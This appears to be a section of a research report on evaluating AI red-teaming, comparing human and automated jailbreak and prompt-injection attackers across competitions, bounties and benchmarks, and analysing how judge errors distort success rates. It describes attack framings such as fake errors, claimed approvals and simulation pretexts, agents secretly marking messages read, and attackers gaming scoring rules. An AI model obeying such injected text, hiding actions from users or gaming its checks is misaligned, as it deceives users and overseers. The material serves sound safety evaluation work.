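Human red-teamers follow the same loop as automated attackers, but they can learn from a failure without a numerical score or a training run. They can read a single refusal and form a theory of what caused it, whereas PISmith learned nothing from GPT-5.6-Luna while every attempt failed.

### How people search

In one scenario from the 464-participant competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing e-mail and wants the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read without telling the user.

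If the assistant summarises the marketing e-mail like any other, it probably didn't take the red-teamer's text as an instruction, so the red-teamer changes how the text is framed. If the assistant warns the user, the red-teamer makes the next draft look less like an attack. If the assistant marks the message as read but tells the user it did so, the red-teamer only needs to get it to stop mentioning the action.

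Most revisions change the framing. The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, such as imitating the agent's own reasoning, reporting a fake error that the requested action would fix, or claiming that colleagues have already approved it. Attempts combined four strategies on average. Imitating the agent's reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts, but nearly all the strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The narrow range suggests that a framing's fit with the scenario matters more than its type, but the evidence is weak because people used the strategies on different models and tasks.

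Red-teamers also change how they divide up the goal. In a jailbreak, they might ask separately for pieces of information that look harmless on their own. AI4I's requests, which were split up in a fixed way, almost never worked on recent models, but a person can see which piece the target refuses and divide it differently.

Human red-teamers can use what they learn on one target against the next. One participant in the prompt-injection competition wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that all presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. With a few words changed, the attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

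Attacks that break robust models transfer best to other models. The organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks across the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust target, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that training attackers on GPT-4o-mini barely helped them against GPT-5.6-Luna.

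### Panels, competitions and bounties

A paid panel consists of a few experts who work on assigned targets for an agreed time. Scale AI used one to test jailbreak defences, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tests companies' models with expert red-teamers. The organiser can give every test case equal attention. But the resulting bound reflects only what those few people managed in the time, and if each case has one expert, the bound for that case reflects only that person's effort.

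An open competition lets anyone enter and pays prizes for successful attacks. A case counts as broken if any entrant breaks it, so the bound reflects the best attempt on each case.

In a bounty, a company offers to pay outsiders who get past a safeguard it has deployed or is about to release. It usually pays only for successes that meet a set standard. The resulting lower bound on worst-case vulnerability reflects the best of the people who chose to take part. Some of the most capable attackers may have stayed out because they had better-paid work or wanted to keep a jailbreak to themselves.

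The size of the group matters most when the necessary skill is rare. Suppose that one red-teamer in 100 could break a particular target. The chance that a randomly chosen group of *m* people includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^m$$

This chance is about 5% for a panel of five and 99% for a competition with 464 entrants. However, the 50 most active people in the prompt-injection competition accounted for about 88% of the activity. If the others barely tried, and the active 50 were no more skilled than average, the chance would be only about 40%. The most active people were probably also among the most skilled, so the real chance should be higher than that, but less searching took place than the number of entrants suggests.

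### Two large competitions

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the two largest competitions for attacks on AI agents, with support from government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier one. Some participants acted as the agent's user and tried to make it break the rules of its deployment, which is close to a jailbreak. Others hid prompt injections in material the agent would read. The later competition allowed only prompt injections, and most of its scenarios also required the agent to hide its actions from the user.

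| | Agent security (2025) | Indirect prompt injection (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of scenarios broken, by model | 100% for every model | 35.1% to 100% |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the last row is closer to a worst-case estimate. In the 2026 competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 (8.5% against 0.5%). The gap was much smaller by scenario, as participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13 (35.1%). They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 320 per scenario, so the 35.1% is an ASR@k with a very large *k*.

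The 2025 competition also allows a rare comparison of prompt injections and direct attacks by a user, since the same pool of people attempted both. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these agents were considerably worse at resisting attacks in outsiders' text than attacks from their own users.

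*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes its success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers usually know less and may well succeed less often. However, the measured rates are still lower bounds on the worst case, as are those from white-box attacks.

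Neither competition gives much support to Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets were harder to break. Across the 13 models in the 2026 competition, the correlation between attack success and score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. The relationship was similarly weak in the 2025 data. Differences in safety training between developers could easily hide a moderate effect in samples this small. Within the Claude family, attacks did succeed less often against the more capable models, at rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

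### Bounties on deployed safeguards

The organisers of the 2026 competition asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. Bounties usually test the filters too, and most of the published results concern jailbreaks of Anthropic's models.

*Constitutional classifiers* are filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of principles about permitted and forbidden content. For the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic recruited red-teamers through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. It gave them ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten. They found none in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts against the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a verified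 universal jailbreak of a newer version of the classifiers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

A universal jailbreak is a much more demanding goal than breaking each request separately. Write *t(i)* for request *i* after the attacker has applied strategy *t* to it. A perfect universal jailbreak would make even the least successful request work, and for any strategy

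$$\min_i s_i(t(i)) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t(i)) \le V(A)$$

Finding a universal jailbreak raises the lower bound on the worst case to nearly 100% for that set of requests. The worst case could still be high if red-teamers don't find one, because *V(A)* lets the attacker use a different input for each request. A target could fail on all ten questions, each because of a different trick, even if no universal jailbreak exists.

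The hours are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and a survey of participants, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that self-reported hours may make the estimate too high. Hours spread over many people also aren't equivalent to one person's sustained effort. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of continuous learning to find, 100 people who each stop after ten hours will contribute 1,000 hours without finding it.

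*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a newer version of the classifiers with eight questions, and counts an answer as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Its count of red-teaming queries includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This excludes people who were using their access for something else, but it would also exclude a red-teamer skilled enough to rarely trigger the classifiers.

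Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before releasing the model in June 2026. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two narrow ones that worked only on specific, fairly simple tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Testers at 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get help with ransomware from Claude Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards, and failed.

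The public bounty's figures work out at one attempt every 36 seconds, which leaves little time to study a reply. Many of the attempts were probably automated or slight variations on one another, so the total of 100,000 may greatly overstate the amount of searching.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release, after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because weaker models could do the same and the company had deliberately set its filters to block some low-risk work. Another outsider claimed a jailbreak soon after launch, but Anthropic denied it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic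 Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The Amazon report is consistent with the bounty's main result, since Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak at the end of June. But the bounty's participants apparently missed a bypass that a different group found.

Whether a find like this counts depends on the company's standard. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to discover and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a lower bound on vulnerability should include every case in which the target gave help that its safeguards were supposed to block.

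### Expert hours to a working jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to find universal jailbreaks for two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break and the later one over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

Part of the increase arises because the expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack, while the later system required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the known attack. Blocking known attacks is real progress, but the factor of 40 probably overstates how much harder it became to invent a jailbreak.

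The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model could be much easier to break on topics other than biology. The Institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters more than the model's general ability. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

The published figures from 2026 concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

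These results can't show whether progress has stalled since the biology series, because companies defend the two topics differently. They do show that a skilled team could still break a leading company's safeguards with seven hours of work. Another team might need longer, and an expert with a better idea might need only an hour.

OpenAI blocked the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before release, though the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether four leading models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. OpenAI's fixes may explain why FAR.AI failed where the Institute had succeeded, but the Institute's experts may also have been better attackers or had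 better access.

### People as a measuring instrument

The results of human red-teaming depend heavily on who takes part. In the 2026 competition, the organisers identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with minimal changes. Four of the five each came from a single participant. If those four people had not taken part, the same models might have looked more robust.

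The 2025 competition rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model, which gave participants more reason to reuse a working attack than to persist with a resistant case. The organisers of the 2026 competition hid the models' names so that reputation wouldn't affect which ones people chose, but participants could still move on when a target proved difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 21,000 per model, so its 35.1% might have been higher with an equal number of attempts.

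OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had developed their attacks on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

Some human red-teamers try to fool the judge instead of the target model. In one scenario in the 2025 competition, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its rules prohibited. One participant got credit for making it repeat "week-end", a French word that looks English, 100 times. Participants could appeal rejections by the automated judges, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. They had no reason to appeal successes they didn't deserve, so appeals corrected only wrongful rejections. When the organisers later turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, they filtered them with a stricter judge.

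People also rarely repeat an attack once it has worked, so their results show that an input can work but give a poor estimate of how often it will. The 2026 competition evaluated each attack once per model, and when the organisers reran the successful attacks on the models they had broken, many failed. Reruns went comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the organisers report only that at least half succeeded.

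The biggest difficulty with human red-teamers is repeating the test on the next version of the model. An evaluator can freeze GPT-Red and run it again a year later, but people keep learning, and a new group will have different skills. Evaluators usually replay the old attacks instead. A selection of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition still worked well on models that weren't in it, including o4-mini. For most of the 19 models in that test, ten attacks per scenario were enough to break nearly every scenario.

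A low replay score is harder to interpret. The 2,679 attacks from the 2026 competition succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had developed 344 of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put it at a disadvantage. But even if all 344 succeeded, the other attacks still worked on it about 37% of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably more robust to this set of attacks. However, nobody had adapted any of them to Gemini 3 Pro, and a person who could read its replies and revise the attacks would probably have broken it more often.

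## How successes are judged, and when the lower bound fails

An attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the target's vulnerability only if the counted successes are real and the attacker used permitted inputs. If the judge mislabels harmless replies as harmful, or the test attack changes something a real attacker couldn't change, the measured rate can exceed the true worst case.

Success is harder to judge for jailbreaks than for most prompt injections. A program can usually check whether an agent sent an e-mail or deleted a file, but a jailbreak judge has to decide whether the model's response amounts to harmful help.

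### How false positives add up

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts that all fail, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures. The evaluator will see about ten apparent breaks. If each attempt was on a different test case, the reported ASR is only 1%. But if the attacker made 100 attempts on each of ten cases, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a given case is

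$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The evaluator would then report about six of the ten cases as broken, although the target never failed. In practice, a judge's errors cluster on certain requests, which lowers this figure, but more attempts still produce more false breaks.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship for one attempt per case. Write *α* for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR for the share of failures that it accepts. The expected measured rate is

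$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time appears to succeed 6.7% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 73% of the time. The judge's errors therefore inflate low success rates and reduce high ones. This makes the lower bound least reliable when real successes are rare, as they are with the most robust models.

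### How accurate the judges are

Many early jailbreak studies counted a reply as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with two others, using eight attacks on three small open models and 50 harmful requests. One alternative was a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The other was a Qwen3 model that followed the grading instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). It rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings into

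$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply counts as a success if *z* is above 0.5. The table shows average success rates for five of the attacks.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
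| Nested science fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

PAIR beats GCG according to the first two judges but loses to it according to the third. Translation drops from first place to last among all eight attacks. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The other disagreements are harder to settle because the replies had no human labels to check the judges against.

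Two studies that did use human labels reached very different conclusions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of labelled replies. The best judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, mainly because most replies in that set were failures. Only 64.7% of the replies it accepted were real successes.

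*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance on replies from four open models. One of these judges, the HarmBench classifier, was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set. The selection of replies explains much of the gap. People labelled only the 6,642 replies that a first judge had already accepted as harmful, and found 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. This selection excluded plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time on ordinary output.

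It is still the more relevant test of an attack's reported successes, which are also replies that a judge has accepted. The labellers were not especially strict either, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked.

A second automated judge is a limited check on the first because judges can make the same mistakes. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and when all but one misclassified a reply, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Even Mu's better judges can produce false successes in long searches. At a false positive rate of 5.8%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 50 independent failures will be counted as a success.

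### Attackers that exploit the score

Repeated sampling produces false positives at a steady rate, but an attacker that optimises the judge's score can increase that rate. A reinforcement-learning attacker gets the same reward for fooling the judge as for breaking the target, and each update makes similar prompts more likely. A language-model search can also move towards prompts that fool the judge, because its highest-scoring prompts become the examples for the next round. If the judge is easier to fool than the target is to break, a stronger optimiser will find the judge's weakness sooner.

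Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker exploit its scoring rule in an experiment on StruQ, a prompt-injection defence. The score measured how likely the protected model was to output a chosen string, and the attacker could choose both the string and the prompt. It soon learned to fill the prompt with many copies of one string and choose that string as the target. Language models tend to continue repeated text, so the score was high, but it wasn't meaningful evidence about the defence. Using a fixed target word removes this shortcut.

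OpenAI's trained attackers found ambiguities in the rules that decided success. In one direct prompt-injection task that Wallace and colleagues describe, the system's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program would count as a violation, though few people would call that a security failure. In another task, the target had to produce valid JSON, a structured data format, and the attacker asked for an object nested at least 50 levels deep. A model that gets the number of brackets wrong does break the rule, but the error shows poor counting rather than a willingness to obey the wrong person.

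Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases, and they kept a collection of them as one of the benchmarks for GPT-5.6. A success rate on that benchmark depends partly on how the checking program applies the rules.

An attacker can benefit from a judge's errors even if it never learns from the judge. Best-of-N is a jailbreak attack that makes small random changes to a prompt's characters. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it tried up to 10,000 variations per request and had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks compared on Gemma-3-1B. Its ASR was the lowest after a correction that multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of judge-accepted replies that were really harmful.

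That correction is probably too large for Best-of-N. A request counts as broken if any of its accepted replies is real. If each accepted reply had a 22% chance of being real, ten of them would include at least one real reply about 90% of the time. Best-of-N's true rank is therefore unclear, but its reported lead is not good evidence that it was the strongest attack.

The same study provides only mixed evidence that optimisation makes judging worse. In several attacks, neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently as the attack progressed. On Llama-3.1-8B, one judge did slightly worse than guessing at telling harmful from harmless replies after the version of GCG that optimises expected harmfulness, and did better after ordinary GCG. This is consistent with judge-guided attacks exploiting judges, but the result covers only one judge and one model.

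### Checking inputs and successes

Rejecting invalid inputs limits the measured success rate to attacks that the intended attacker could make. In GPT-Red's training, programs and judge models reject attacks that change anything a realistic outsider couldn't. Some tasks also require the attack to match the format of a genuine tool response or stay within a length limit. In jailbreak tasks, the filters reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. An attack that fails these checks might still break the target, but it would establish a lower bound on the target's vulnerability to a more powerful attacker.

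Scale AI also had to decide which successes to count when it had human red-teamers attack jailbreak defences. One defence, CYGNET, ended a conversation in its chat interface as soon as it detected harmful content, but developers with programmatic access could continue. The red-teamers succeeded on 17 of 240 requests only by continuing after such a stop. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) left these 17 out of the main result because an ordinary chat user could not have continued.

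Human successes also went through several checks. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for a request and rated the outcome. If the attempt was only partly successful, a second red-teamer started over. A reviewer then checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a new red-teamer made one more attempt, which a second reviewer checked. Finally, a success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the conversation as containing a harmful reply.

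For the automated attacks, Li and colleagues reversed the order and had GPT-4o judge the replies first. People then reviewed all 464 replies that it flagged as harmful. GPT-4o had often flagged partial answers, harmful text unrelated to the request, or replies that only repeated material from the prompt. The reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen replies from the nearly 3,900 that GPT-4o had labelled harmless, and found no missed jailbreaks. With 95% confidence, that puts the share of jailbreaks among the replies labelled harmless below about 3%, so GPT-4o could still have missed more than 100.

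Li and colleagues say they counted an automated success only if both GPT-4o and a human reviewer accepted it. However, the published rates for the six automated attacks imply exactly 464 successes in total, the number that GPT-4o flagged on its own. These rates may therefore include replies that the reviewers rejected, which would make the automated attacks look more successful than they were.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. In their human competition, a program decided whether each prompt injection had worked, and people settled appeals when the program got it wrong. Entrants also had to let the agent finish the user's own task. This requirement did not apply to the automated attacks, so the researchers dropped it when reporting the human results.

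Manual checking takes less work than the number of attempts suggests, because one genuine success is enough for a test case to count as broken. A reviewer can read the replies graded as successes for that case and stop at the first genuine one. The lower bound stays valid even if nobody reads the replies graded as failures. When few attacks succeed, a single check can change the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 by replaying human attacks from the 464-participant prompt-injection competition, and the only apparent success turned out to be a grading error.

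### Real failures that the judge misses

A judge that misses real successes leaves the lower bound valid but makes it too low. This is reasonable when the aim is to prove that a model is vulnerable, but dangerous when a developer wants to claim that a model is safe, because the missed successes make the model seem more robust than it is.

In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o accepted 88% to 94% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues discarded the rest and describe the result as a conservative lower bound. One likely cause of the disagreement is that GPT-4o judged each reply separately. A person can ask for harmful information in pieces, so that no single reply looks harmful.

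Judges can also miss a successful attack because of the reply's style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested how often four safety judges label harmful replies as safe when the style of the replies changes or an attacker modifies the output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites it among work showing that small changes in style can substantially increase this error. This matters when comparing attacks because the attack affects the style of the reply. An attack that asks for a story or a poem may be credited with fewer successes than one that produces a plain list of instructions, even if both obtain the same information.

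An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate by solving the earlier equation for *α*:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a measured ASR of 20% becomes about 18% after correction. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which the evaluator should obtain from human labels on the same target and attack. It also assumes one attempt per case. For longer searches, checking the successes directly is safer.

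### Compliant answers and useful answers

A target can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because few evaluators can tell a good weapon design from a bad one, and nobody should test such a design. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

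They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before the refusal training or instructions, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. The tax is the relative drop from BaseUtil to JailUtil, so a model that goes from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. JailUtil excludes refusals, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

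The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks with similar success rates. Filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, could reduce it by up to 92% in mathematics. Some of this loss probably occurred because the attacks changed the question itself, although Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR instructed to change only the surrounding text.

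These results are from Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and stronger models may handle convoluted prompts better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more recent models keep their abilities when jailbroken. The tax is therefore not a reason to discount jailbreak results in general.

Evaluators also disagree about whether usefulness should count. Under the StrongREJECT guidance, graders should look for factual errors and penalise unreadable output, whereas the labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* ignored whether instructions would work. Counting compliance is the better test of whether safety training failed, since a model that complies with a dangerous request has failed even if its answer contains mistakes. Estimating real-world danger requires measuring usefulness as well. A study that reports only compliance or only usefulness can't support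 a claim about the other.

### Whether success rates can be compared across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. A comparison is fair only if the rates describe the same quantity and each measures it accurately. Rates based on different numbers of attempts do not describe the same quantity. Judge errors can make the rates inaccurate, even when two studies use the same judge.

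They illustrate this with two systems that both fail on half of all attacks. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but makes different kinds of mistakes on one than on the other.

| | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, though the two are equally vulnerable. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem with real models. Their judges often misclassified a typical safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

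The number of attempts can matter as much as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 undisguised requests from an earlier jailbreak comparison and sampled 50 replies to each, with highly random sampling. At least one reply passed the judge on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, but a new attack's success is weak evidence that the attack itself helps unless it clearly beats repeating the plain request.

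Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary level of randomness. After 100 replies per undisguised request, Llama 2 7B appeared to fail on every request under the refusal-phrase test and on half under the StrongREJECT instructions. In another experiment, on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests led the nested-fiction attack by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers changed how many replies each attack could collect and how the rewriting search was organised.

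A reply that a competent reviewer has accepted as a success still shows that the target can fail on that case, whichever study found it, and the reviewer can add it to the union of known failures. Rankings of attackers are much less reliable. A large gap is evidence that one attacker is stronger if both were tested on the same cases with the same limits and people checked the successes of each. A gap of a few points between papers that used different judges is almost no evidence of that.

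## Attackers compared on the same targets

In a fair comparison, every attacker has the same frozen target, test cases and permitted inputs, and uses a similar amount of effort. Published comparisons rarely meet all of these conditions. Human red-teamers have done much better than automated attackers in some, about as well in others and much worse in others, depending partly on which condition was missing.

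### People against six automated attacks

Much of the reputation of human red-teamers comes from Scale AI's 2024 experiment on jailbreaks, in which Li and colleagues attacked four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The first defence, RR, uses circuit breaking. LAT trains the model to stay safe while a program disturbs its internal activations. DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. CYGNET is a closed commercial model that also uses circuit breaking.

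At least six experienced red-teamers worked on each defence, through a chat window that showed them only the model's replies. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. The six automated attacks used HarmBench's default settings. GCG and AutoPrompt used the models' weights. PAIR refined its prompts, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer mutated existing jailbreaks, and Zero-Shot had a language model write prompts without feedback. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

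| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| Zero-Shot | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% |

The combined row counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks broke it. On DERTA, the combined rate was nearly double that of the best single attack, because the attacks broke different requests. Human red-teamers' success rate was still higher than the combined rate, by 19.6 percentage points on DERTA and 65.4 points on LAT.

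The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. The automated attacks' success rates against RR and LAT differed by only 1.7 points, but human red-teamers broke LAT far more often than RR.

On CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, and the published rate for automated attacks was 0%. The two numbers come from different experiments, so this apparent gap, the largest of all, is unreliable. Li and colleagues could not run their automated attacks on CYGNET because it is closed. They took the zeros from its developers' paper, which used the same requests but possibly a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). The 70.4% is a valid lower bound on CYGNET's vulnerability, but it can't be compared with the zeros to measure how much better people did.

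Li and colleagues warn against treating even the other three results as a "one-to-one comparison with automated attacks". The human red-teamers could use several turns, and did in 91.6% of their successful jailbreaks, whereas every automated attack had to work in a single prompt. Some automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the humans did not. The humans also had a time limit, while the automated attacks had a limit on steps. The study left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available.

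The red-teamers also adapted their tactics to each defence, but nobody adapted the automated attacks. In a survey after the experiment, red-teamers said that RR tended to produce gibberish in response to certain words, so they agreed on substitutes with the model before asking their real question. Asking for the opposite of what they wanted worked reliably on DERTA and CYGNET but hardly worked on LAT, so they used other tactics there. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of adapting.

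People also outperformed automated attacks in a smaller test on a model trained with RMU, a method meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Their success rate at recovering answers to the 43 questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The conditions favoured people more than in the main experiment, because they could choose which questions to attempt and spend as long as they liked on each.

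### Circuit breakers as a yardstick

Several groups attacked the circuit-breaker defence with HarmBench requests, and their results show how much the measured vulnerability of one defence can depend on the attacker.

| Study | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Geisler and colleagues | GCG | 2% |
| Li and colleagues | GCG | 2.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% |
| Geisler and colleagues | GCG aimed at expected harmfulness | 23% |
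| Li and colleagues | People, over several turns | 51.7% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 100% |

The two GCG results are close, which suggests that the first two groups' targets and requests were similar enough to compare. The last row needs more care because Nasr and colleagues' attacker had a description of the defence, scores based on token probabilities and up to 160 candidates per request, while the people at Scale AI had only the replies and half an hour.

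The scoring differed too, since Scale AI's checks probably discarded some real human jailbreaks. The studies also used different selections of HarmBench requests and may have attacked different protected models.

These differences matter for ranking the attackers but much less for judging the defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker wrote ordinary text that any user could have typed, so all its successes count against the defence. If the targets were close enough to compare, the six default attacks had missed more than nine tenths of the vulnerable requests, and people had missed almost half. People looked like the strongest attackers in 2024 partly because the automated attacks they were compared with were so weak.

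### Ranking automated attacks on one benchmark

The Scale AI study also left out some of the stronger automated attacks. Yu and colleagues report results for five attacks on the same HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the ASR on the ordinary model, then on a version protected by DACE, which trains the model against an attacker that learns alongside it. The figures for the ordinary models come from an earlier study that used the same protocol.

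| Jailbreak attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% → 42.8% | 79.1% → 22.8% | 59.7% → 22.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% → 33.4% | 49.7% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% → 22.2% | 42.2% → 16.3% | 34.7% → 7.2% |
| PAIR | 44.4% → 17.8% | 31.9% → 12.5% | 37.2% → 7.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% → 10.3% | 44.7% → 7.5% | 20.6% → 2.2% |
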